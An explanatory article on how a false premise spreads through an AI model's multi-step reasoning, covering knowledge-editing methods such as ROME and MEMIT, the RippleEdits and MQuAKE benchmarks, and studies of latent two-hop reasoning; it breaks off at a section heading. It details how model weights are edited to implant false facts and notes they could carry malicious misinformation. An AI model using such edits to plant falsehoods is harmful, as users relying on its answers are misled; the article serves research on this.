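# How one false premise spreads through multi-step reasoning in AI systems

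## What it means for a false premise to spread

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons in several steps, a false premise is an untrue statement that it can use to reach other conclusions. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions by linking facts. To name the emergency number at a museum, a model may have to connect the museum to a city, the city to a country and the country to a number. A model that has the city wrong can then give the wrong emergency number, and the wrong local language as well, without making any further mistake. It can still give the right number if it learned that answer separately in training and doesn't use the city to reach it.

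A false premise can enter an AI system in six ways. Two change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine what the model outputs. An engineer can alter the weights directly to change one stored fact, which researchers call *knowledge editing*, or train the model further on documents that treat a falsehood as true. The premise can also come from a user's question in the *prompt*, the text the model receives when someone uses it. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a *chain of thought*, and a wrong step becomes part of the input to the next. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, and one of those documents may contain the false premise. When several models work together as agents, one agent can pass its error to the others in a message. A falsehood in the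 weights affects every later conversation, whereas one in a prompt normally lasts only for that conversation.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Most experiments write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used triples in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where a language model stores facts, and built a method that replaces the object while keeping the subject and relation. Replacing Paris with Rome gives "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which has become a stock example in this research.

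A large set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which entities are points and relations are the links between them. Reasoning means moving along these links, and each inference that connects one fact to the next is a *hop*. "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" has a two-hop answer because it needs two linked facts, the tower's city and that city's country. If the first fact is false, the wrong country is one hop from the false premise, and that country's official language is two hops away.

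*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the *ripple effect* of an edit as the set of other facts that must change with it, and the edit's severity as the size of that set. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because the Colosseum's country and the city's language would also have to change. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling would require far fewer changes. The paper's test set, RippleEdits, is limited to facts within two hops of the edit, and it also checks facts that should not change.

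If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its country must change to Italy and the local language to Italian. The change must also hold when a question calls the tower "la dame de fer" or the best-known structure by Gustave Eiffel's company. The tower's height and engineer must stay the same. The Colosseum must stay in Rome, because a city can have more than one landmark.

The premise that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome leaves other consequences open. Someone could have taken the tower apart and moved it, or Eiffel's company could have built it in Rome in the first place. If the company built it there, the 1889 World's Fair, for which Paris got the tower, might have taken place in Rome as well. It is also unclear who would visit the Champ de Mars now, and what they would go to see.

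A check on what should stay the same after an edit can pass a text in which the false premise has had no effect. The rating instructions in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) explain when a passage agrees with the old facts, using the example of an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. One passage gets top marks for keeping the tower's completion date, though it also calls the tower a symbol of Italian culture, which the edit does not imply. Another gets top marks for keeping the Champ de Mars in Paris, though the same sentence leaves the Eiffel Tower in Paris too.

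### One changed fact does not settle the others

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives an example. A database holds that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements has to be given up, and logic does not determine which. Giving up the rule about swans raises another choice, between "all European swans except this one are white" and "all except some of the Swedish ones are".

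A common answer is to rank beliefs by how much they explain and give up the lowest-ranked first. This helps a little with the tower, because a reviser would keep the map of Europe and give up some of the tower's history. But the ranking gives no basis for deciding whether the tower moved to Rome or stood there from the start.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) use this to criticize research on model editing in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country, and nobody can say exactly what probability an edited model should give to "Obama is American". Simple edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible addresses. Edits also tend to come without context.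 A researcher who changes the ending of "The Space Needle is in" to "London" supplies no source, evidence or conversation that would help to interpret the claim.

The criticism applies to false premises from any entry point, and it limits what a test can count as an error. When the premise leaves a consequence open, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the premise failed to spread, nor does a changed answer prove that it spread correctly. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about coherence, the requirement that beliefs not contradict one another. Coherence requires that a conflict be resolved but may not specify how. The paper also doubts that the requirement applies to every language model, since a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs in the relevant sense. Spread can be measured whether or not a model has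 beliefs, because the measurements concern its outputs.

One practical way to narrow the choice is to describe the altered world in more detail. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that teaching a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not specify whether the length of a year should change. For each false claim, they therefore wrote several paragraphs about a world where it is true, including some of its implications, and generated training documents from that description.

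The other approach is to build an artificial dataset in which the right answer can be computed. Hase and colleagues generated text from the public database Wikidata, with known dependencies between facts. For example, where a person studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained a small language model on this text from scratch and fitted a statistical model to the same text, which gave the exact probability that every other fact should have after an edit. When they edited the language model, it completed the edited sentences correctly every time, but it was right in only 1% of cases on dependent facts whose most likely answer should have changed. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs had only 83 million parameters. Even so, the poor spread can't be explained by uncertainty about the right answers, because the statistical model supplied them.

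### Adoption and reach

A system can mention a false premise without relying on it, or the reverse. In *From Spark to Fire*, a study of errors in groups of cooperating agents, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a conclusion would still hold if the false claim were absent or negated. If it would not, the agent has relied on the claim, even if it never stated it. *Adoption* here means reliance in that sense. Xie and colleagues use a looser standard, since they also count an agent that asserts the claim outright, though they exclude mentions that reject it.

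Suppose a traveller writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks for a phrasebook to use at the ticket office. A model that recommends an Italian phrasebook has relied on the premise, even if its reply never names Rome, because the recommendation makes no sense without it. The model's answer to a question about currency would not show whether it had relied on the premise, because the answer is the euro for both Paris and Rome.

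How a tester removes the premise matters. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten openly downloadable models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. In some cases, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. The models answered correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority within the same conversation and asked again. B was still the right choice because of its score, but the models picked B only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal should have changed the answer, they were right 93.1% of the time. Letting the models write brief reasoning raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%.

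So a model may abandon a conclusion because someone retracted something, even if the conclusion didn't depend on it. If a tester told the model to forget about Rome and the phrasebook changed, the tester couldn't tell whether the choice of phrasebook had depended on Rome or the model was only reacting to the retraction. A *paired test* avoids this problem by running the same task twice from the beginning, once with the false premise and once without, and keeping everything else the same.

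Adoption describes a single conclusion, while *reach* is the share of conclusions at a given number of hops that change to what the false premise implies. If a tester asks ten questions whose answers lie two hops from the tower's location, and four answers change to the ones that Rome implies, reach at two hops is 40%. An answer that changes to something else, say from French to Spanish, is an error but does not count towards reach.

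### Four outcomes

A model exposed to the claim about the tower can reject it, repeat it without using it, use it in only some conclusions, or use it throughout. The made-up answers below show why asking a single question is not enough to distinguish these outcomes.

| Outcome | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | What language do its ticket sellers speak? | Which famous tower stands in Paris? |
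|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Paris | French | The Eiffel Tower |
| Recited but not used | Rome | French | The Eiffel Tower |
| Used in some conclusions | Rome | Italian | The Eiffel Tower |
| Used throughout | Rome | Italian | Not the Eiffel Tower |

A false premise is harder to reject when detecting it requires combining several facts. *MultiHoax* (2025) is a set of such questions, created partly because newer models had learned to handle the more obvious false premises in earlier tests. Slocum and colleagues call reciting a changed fact "parroting", and a test that asks only for that fact would score parroting as a complete success.

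A model may apply a false premise to some prompts and not others. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trials of Meng and colleagues' editing method, mostly on the early language model GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt that named the tower produced text that placed it across from St Peter's Basilica. A prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower produced text about the Colosseum, as if no edit had taken place, and a prompt about Paris still produced text that placed the tower in Paris. These results come from a handful of hand-picked prompts on old models, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the same model can place the tower in either city, depending on whether the prompt starts from the tower or from the city.

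It is harder to show that a model uses a false premise throughout its reasoning, because there is always another question to test. Slocum and colleagues came close with a model trained on a false inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, and the training also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the model to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

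### When spread is the right result

If engineers really rebuilt the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that kept recommending French phrasebooks would be wrong. A true update should spread exactly as far as a false premise with the same content. A system that blocked all spread could learn only isolated sentences.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested this kind of learning with 75 invented but plausible news items and five questions on the consequences of each. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 3 billion parameters or more did well when the item was in the prompt. They did poorly after plain further training on the item, without it in the prompt. A person would want the news to spread further in these models, but the same inferences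 that yield 28 from a correct definition would yield a wrong number from a false one.

The harder decision is whether to accept a claim at all. In the standard theory of belief revision, a reviser always accepts the new statement and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this the most controversial of the theory's basic rules for revision and covers alternatives in which a reviser can reject some new statements. Hase and colleagues found the same gap in tests of edited models. These tests do not separate updates that a model should accept from false claims that it should resist. A low reach is good only if the premise was false, so a fair test of any safeguard has to include true updates as well.

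### How quickly errors multiply

A modest difference in adoption rate can greatly change how many conclusions a false premise corrupts. Suppose every fact supports *b* further conclusions, and a system carries a corrupted fact into each of them with probability *a*, the adoption rate per hop. The expected number of corrupted conclusions *h* hops from the premise is then (*ab*)^*h*. The table uses *b* = 3 and two adoption rates invented for illustration.

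| Hops from the premise | Conclusions in all | Corrupted, *a* = 0.9 | Corrupted, *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.3 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 27 | 19.7 | 0.73 |

The number of corrupted conclusions grows with every hop if *ab* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With three conclusions per fact, an adoption rate above one third is enough for growth. Reach is a share, which in this model equals *a*^*h* and so falls with distance at both adoption rates. At *a* = 0.9, reach drops from 90% at the first hop to 73% at the third, while the number of wrong conclusions rises sevenfold. A decline in reach therefore does not rule out a growing amount of damage.

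The formula overstates the spread because it leaves out correction and alternative routes to an answer. A later step may contradict an earlier one and lead the system to repair it, which is why the equations that Xie and colleagues fit to groups of agents include a recovery rate. A model may also have "the ticket sellers speak French" stored as a separate fact, in which case it doesn't use the corrupted city to reach the answer.

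Dependence between steps can also carry an error forward. *THOR* (2026), a proposed method for answering multi-hop questions, includes an example in which the first step confuses a book's author with someone connected to the film. The next step looks up the education of the film director Peter Jackson and finds sound evidence. A checker that tests only whether the evidence supports that step would accept it, and each later step uses the wrong person.

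Let *a* be 0.3 again, but suppose the system adopts the premise completely in 30% of runs and rejects it completely in the other 70%. The average number of corrupted conclusions is still 0.9 at the first hop, but it rises to 2.7 at the second and 8.1 at the third, compared with 0.81 and 0.73 under the formula. A tester cannot distinguish these two systems by measuring the adoption rate at one hop, and so has to follow the same runs for several hops.

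## How far an edited fact reaches in tests of its consequences

Knowledge editing is the most controlled way to put a false premise into a model, because researchers choose the fact, know when it was added and can test the same model before and after. When they change the weights, the model typically repeats the new fact almost every time but reaches only a minority of the conclusions that follow from it. Some of its other answers also change, including some that the edit should not have affected.

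### How ROME changes a fact

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on each token separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which modules supply a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

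"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment that ran the model GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. In the normal run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The second run added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. The third run kept the noise but restored a single vector from the normal run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability came back. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

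Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), therefore changes one matrix of weights, *W*, in the feed-forward module of one middle layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table. A vector that stands for the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject (the value) comes out. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the key, *k*. The program gives the model 50 short random texts followed by "Eiffel Tower" and averages the vectors that reach *W* at the last token of the name.
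2. Find a new value, *v*. The program searches for an output vector that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as a tower.
3. Change the matrix so that *k* produces *v*. The new matrix is *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*) and *C* summarizes the keys that the layer receives from ordinary Wikipedia text.

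Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. The keys of other subjects also pass through the changed matrix, and each one's output shifts in proportion to its overlap with the tower's key, weighted by *C*. The formula minimizes these shifts across typical text, but it can't make them all zero.

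None of the three steps mentions Italy, so the model's answer about the tower's country will change only if its later layers happen to use the new value to look up Rome's country. The edit also doesn't work in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

ROME did very well on three tests used at the time, none of which covered the consequences of an edited fact. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the new object became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of edits and in 99.1% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing.

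### MEMIT, MEND and in-context editing

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which divides the change among several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT first calculates the vector the subject would need at layer 8 for the model to express the new fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing one layer alters the input to every later layer, so MEMIT measures the keys again before each step.

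Within a layer, MEMIT chooses the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over the old and new facts together, so no single fact has to fit exactly. The change to the weights is *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹, where *K* holds the keys of all the new facts, *R* is the difference between their target and current outputs, and *C* represents the old keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time after 10,000 MEMIT edits, and 21.0% of the time after ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent this family of methods.

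*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which edits a model without locating the fact. It starts from the gradient, the adjustment that ordinary training on the new answer would make to each weight. Training on a single example tends to overfit, so small helper networks learn to turn the gradient into a better adjustment. The gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, and the helpers process those vectors instead of the full matrix. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, that means 20,000 numbers rather than 100 million.

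MEND trains its helpers with two goals: the edited model should give the new answer to a rephrased question, and its predictions for a random unrelated input should stay the same. Neither goal covers a question about the tower's country, so the helpers aren't trained to spread an edit to its consequences. *PropMEND* (2025), which extends MEND to make edits spread, calls the structure of this training a major limitation.

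In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The version that Cohen and colleagues tested states the fact before the question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". The method also works on closed models such as GPT-3, whose weights outside researchers can't change.

### Six tests of a ripple

Cohen and colleagues write an edit δ as a change from (*e*, *r*, *o*) to (*e*, *r*, *o*\*), where *e* is the subject, *r* the relation, *o* the old object and *o*\* the new one. The edit's ripple effect is the set R(δ), and its severity is the size of that set, |R(δ)|. Nobody can list the whole set for an edit about something as famous as the Eiffel Tower, so RippleEdits uses six kinds of question to test a sample of it and some facts outside it.

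| Criterion | What it checks | Example for the tower in Rome | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the logic of the relation, such as a place within a place | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Compositionality I | The edit joined to a fact about the new object | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | The edit joined to a fact about another subject | In which city is the tower that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne? | Rome |
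| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Where is "la dame de fer"? | Rome |
| Preservation | Other objects of a relation that allows several | Which landmark other than the Eiffel Tower is in Rome? | The Colosseum, for example |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | Who built the Eiffel Tower? | Eiffel's company |

The preservation example has to state the edit in reverse, adding the tower to Rome's list of landmarks, because a tower stands in only one city.

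To build the test set, Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata and wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. The abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, but the three subsets in the paper add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts, which were true but too new for most of the models to have learned. The other 2,000 are false facts, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The false object is always of the right type, as in "the capital of France is London". Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset.

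Two filters make the scores easier to interpret. An edit counts only if the model gives the new object when asked for it directly, and a test question counts only if the model could answer it before the edit. For example, a model that couldn't name the river that runs through Rome before the edit doesn't lose points for failing to name the Tiber afterward. For GPT-J, the filters left only about a third of the questions on recent and random facts, compared with three quarters of those on popular subjects.

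### What RippleEdits found in 2023

The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the models that Cohen and colleagues tested. In-context editing beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 points on the larger GPT-NeoX.

These averages are not measures of reach, because they mix questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should not. They also include subject aliasing, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting and which asks for the edited fact under another name. The results for GPT-2 XL show the parts separately, as average accuracy over the three subsets:

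| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

In the first three columns, a right answer generally means that the edit spread as it should, and no method achieved this more than about 39% of the time. The last column covers facts that the model knew before the edit and that the edit should not have touched, and the model lost more than 60% of them. An edit could leave the model's answer about the tower's river unchanged and still make the model unable to say who built the tower.

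After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower for popular subjects because they have many more related facts to update. Part of the gap may also come from the filters, which left a different mix of questions in each subset.

When edited models failed these tests, they had usually changed their original answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and editing method. The model had kept its original answer in only 10% to 32% of each sample. In the rest, it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", or produced a wrong object or unrelated text. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of the failures were unchanged answers, 45% were abstentions and 34.5% were wrong or unrelated text. The scoring partly explains why unchanged answers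 were a minority. When the original answer is still correct after the edit, keeping it counts as a success, so the model can fail only by changing it.

In-context editing made LLaMA abstain even more often, in 71% of its failures. An abstention doesn't add to the edited fact's reach, but the user still loses an answer that the model could give before the edit.

### Longer chains and a faulty test set

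RippleEdits only tests facts within two hops of the edit. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a test set of the same name with questions that need two, three or four linked facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The paper's main result became the standard evidence that weight edits don't spread to a fact's consequences. GPT-J could answer 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing, but after ROME edits it gave the new correct answer to only 7.6%. This was under lenient scoring, since each question came in three wordings and the model only had to answer one of them correctly.

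The test set had serious errors. Researchers usually ran a sample of 3,000 questions, often with the edits for all of them applied at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits meant for one question then changed the right answers to others, which made the answer key wrong for 998 of the 3,000. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that number and found more problems, including two edits that gave the Ford Mustang different makers, Nintendo and Fiat.

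In 672 questions, all three wordings left out part of the chain. One question was supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every version asked for Mohler's own religion. A model that had fully incorporated a change to his employer should still give the same answer, and the test would count that as a failure to spread. Such errors make reach look lower than it is, however many edits are applied at once. Edits for different questions, by contrast, can conflict only when a tester applies them together.

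The MQuAKE team accepted the findings and released a second version of the 3,000 questions, which removes the conflicts between edits but not the incomplete wordings. Zhong and colleagues then tested two methods on the original sample, the second version and their own repaired version, each time with the edits for 1,000 questions active. The weaker method scored 14.4%, 14.1% and 14.6% respectively, while the stronger one scored 36.1%, 41.0% and 57.4%. Both methods store their edits outside the model, so the comparison doesn't directly test ROME. It does suggest that the errors mainly lowered the scores of good methods and are unlikely to explain a score as low as 7.6%.

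The lead of in-context editing depends on the model and the test. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RippleCoT*, compared the methods on both test sets:

| Model and test set | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MQuAKE | 18.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-J, RippleEdits | 48.4% | 26.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, MQuAKE | 12.2% | 20.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, RippleEdits | 68.7% | 82.0% |

On GPT-J, in-context editing was far ahead on one test and far behind on the other. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning steps and the answer. This raised Vicuna-7B's score on MQuAKE from 20.6% to 87.3%. Evidently, a model can fail to use a fact in its prompt until something leads it to work through the reasoning steps.

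### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have distinguished an edit's failure to spread from gaps in the model's knowledge. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, asked an edited GPT-J for each fact in a two-hop question and then for the final answer, with a prompt that encouraged it to answer without intermediate steps. When they edited the first fact in layer 5, the model gave the edited fact 92.5% of the time and the other fact 90.8%. If those were independent and the model always combined what it knew, it would have got about 84% of the two-hop questions right, but it got only 28.3%.

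When the edited fact came second in the chain, the model answered only 3.9% of the two-hop questions correctly, although it gave the edited fact 79.7% of the time and the other fact 74.9% of the time when asked for each separately. Editing a later layer raised accuracy on these questions to 10.0% but lowered it when the edited fact came first. The order in which the layers look up facts seems to affect the results, as the next section explains.

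He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers at once. Average accuracy on two-hop questions roughly doubled, from 16.1% to 31.6%. But on a separate test, the share of similar subjects that kept their old object fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. With this method, edits that reached further also changed more facts that should have stayed the same. These tests used GPT-J, a model from 2021, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

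Work on newer models often uses easier measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested its own editing method, JNO, on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using 200 questions from the corrected MQuAKE. JNO beat the best earlier method tested by a relative 6.3% on two-hop questions and 15.8% on four-hop questions. The test counted a response as correct if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would have written something else. JNO also handled edits together when a question involved several, so the test measures how well a model combines coordinated edits rather than how far a single edit spreads.

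*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects on models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. A basic version of MEMIT often failed to insert the new fact because most of the names were several tokens long. Among the edits that both this version and a corrected one could insert, accuracy on logical generalization was 33% for one model (nine edits) and 50% for another (eight edits). These samples are too small for a comparison with the older models.

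Published scores for the same method can differ widely. Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers, lists MEMIT at 26.4% on two-hop questions with Llama 3 in *Multi-hop Knowledge Editing on MQUAKE*. In *Multi-hop Knowledge Editing on MQuAKE CF v2*, which covers the corrected questions, it lists MEMIT at 1.1%, but MEMIT also scores only 0.4% there on the edited facts themselves. Hardly any of the edits worked, so the 1.1% can't be used to judge how far an edited fact spreads. RippleEdits avoids this problem by counting only successful edits.

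MQuAKE scores don't show how an edit's reach changes with distance, meaning the number of hops between the edited fact and the answer. In the Llama 3 listing, ROME scores 40.7% on two-hop questions, 47.3% on three-hop questions and 32.2% on four-hop questions. But a longer question can include more than one edited fact, and an edit at the end of a four-hop chain is closer to the answer than one at the start of a two-hop chain. To measure reach at each distance, a tester would have to edit one fact and vary only the number of hops between it and the answer.

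### Is low reach a form of containment?

Suppose someone edits an open model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then shares it. Nearly everyone who asks the model where the tower is will get the answer "Rome". Of those who ask which country it is in, some will get "Italy", some "France", and some an answer that fits neither city. The edit's spread is limited only in the sense that most of the conclusions implied by the false premise will not appear in the model's answers.

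A model that doesn't carry an edited false fact through to its consequences still asserts the fact itself, and for many purposes that is the whole harm. Someone who wants a model to give out a wrong emergency number can edit the number directly, without needing a second reasoning step. Someone who also wants the consequences can insert them as separate edits, since MEMIT can store thousands of facts at once. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation.

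Editing can also damage facts that the false premise gives no reason to change, as the losses in relation specificity show. An auditor who asks for both the tower's city and its language may detect the edit by noticing that the answers don't match, but a user who asks only one question won't see the contradiction.

How far an edit spreads also depends on its subject. The gap between random and popular subjects on GPT-J suggests that a false fact about an obscure subject can spread further than one about a famous landmark, and fewer people would recognize it as false.

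The low figures are partly due to how some testers ask their questions. In tests by He and colleagues, the model answered directly. If an edited model first writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", that sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of its answer, much as if someone had put the false fact in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues got gains from worked examples, which suggests that the false premise could then affect many more conclusions, although they edited the prompt rather than the weights. In models that routinely write out their reasoning, an edited fact may therefore affect more conclusions than these tests found.

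Low reach may not last, because researchers regard it as a defect. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored higher on RippleEdits when they applied it to larger models. *ChainEdit* (2025) targets logical generalization, which it describes as the most challenging kind of ripple effect, and PropMEND and JNO are also designed to carry edits further. These methods cannot distinguish a true update from a false one, so any gain in reach would apply to both.

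## Why an edited fact reaches some inferences inside a model and not others

A model that answers without writing out any steps has to reason inside the network, in a single pass through the layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. To complete the sentence "The river that runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", an unedited model needs two facts, that the tower stands in Paris and that the Seine runs through Paris. Paris is the *bridge entity*, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, and the sentence never names it. If someone edits the model to place the tower in Rome, the bridge entity should become Rome and the answer the Tiber.

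### Evidence for two lookups in one pass

The simplest account has three stages. The early layers identify the city, which is the bridge entity, at "stands", the token where its description ends. Attention in the middle layers carries the city's identity to the last token, "is". The later layers look up the city's river. A pass goes through the layers once, in order, so the river lookup can use only facts stored in the layers that remain.

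Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of both lookups in LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts. For the first hop, they checked whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" moved the model's internal vectors closer to the name Stevie Wonder than "the singer of 'Thriller'" did. At the best layer, this happened 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, against 50% by chance. For the second hop, they nudged a vector towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer about the singer's mother moved closer to its answer about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did so 64% of the time in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. The larger model was therefore better at the first lookup but not at the second.

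Both signs appeared together on at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely by question type. In the largest model, it exceeded 64% for 12 of the 52 types, while others showed little sign of two lookups. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls a two-hop answer as a fact in its own right, editing the facts behind it will never be enough to change that answer.

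Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, worked out where in the network the lookups happen. They used a method called Patchscopes, which copies vectors from the middle of a two-hop pass into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. They noted the first layer whose vector produced the name of the bridge entity or the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

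The paper also examines questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. Feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one gives the model more layers in which to finish. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token's vector was used. These figures are generous because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The paper's explanation is that the first lookup finishes too late, after the computation has passed the layers that hold the second fact. The layer measurements support this only partly. On average, the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

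Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tested the account more directly by swapping the bridge entity. While a model processed "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such swaps worked 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the later layers usually use a wrong entity once it reaches the last token.

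In two-hop questions, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) often doesn't reach the last token. Yao and colleagues studied questions where Llama 3 had learned both facts but could not use the second in any two-hop question they tried. They could detect the bridge entity at the last token in only 18% of these questions, compared with 68% of those the model answered correctly. Manually copying the entity to that position corrected many of the failures.

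### Longer chains don't always follow the order

The answer to a multi-hop question sometimes becomes readable inside a model before the entities that lead to it, which should not happen if the model takes one hop after another. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from using Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name at layer 5.6.

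Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, and that attention in the later layers selects among them. If so, the words of a question can bring up the final answer before the model has worked out every entity in between. If "Eiffel Tower" and "river" together are enough to bring up the Seine, editing the model to place the tower in Rome may not change the answer.

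The finding leaves the two-hop account largely intact, because Liu and colleagues saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. Even on four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appears in GPT-J at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5, though GPT-J answered only 42 of these questions correctly. Even when an answer is readable inside the model, it may not influence what the model writes. Liu and colleagues found that disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens hurt GPT-J's answers more than disrupting the subject's name did. The effect at the last tokens was much weaker in Llama 3.

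### The edit can sit in a layer that the second hop has already passed

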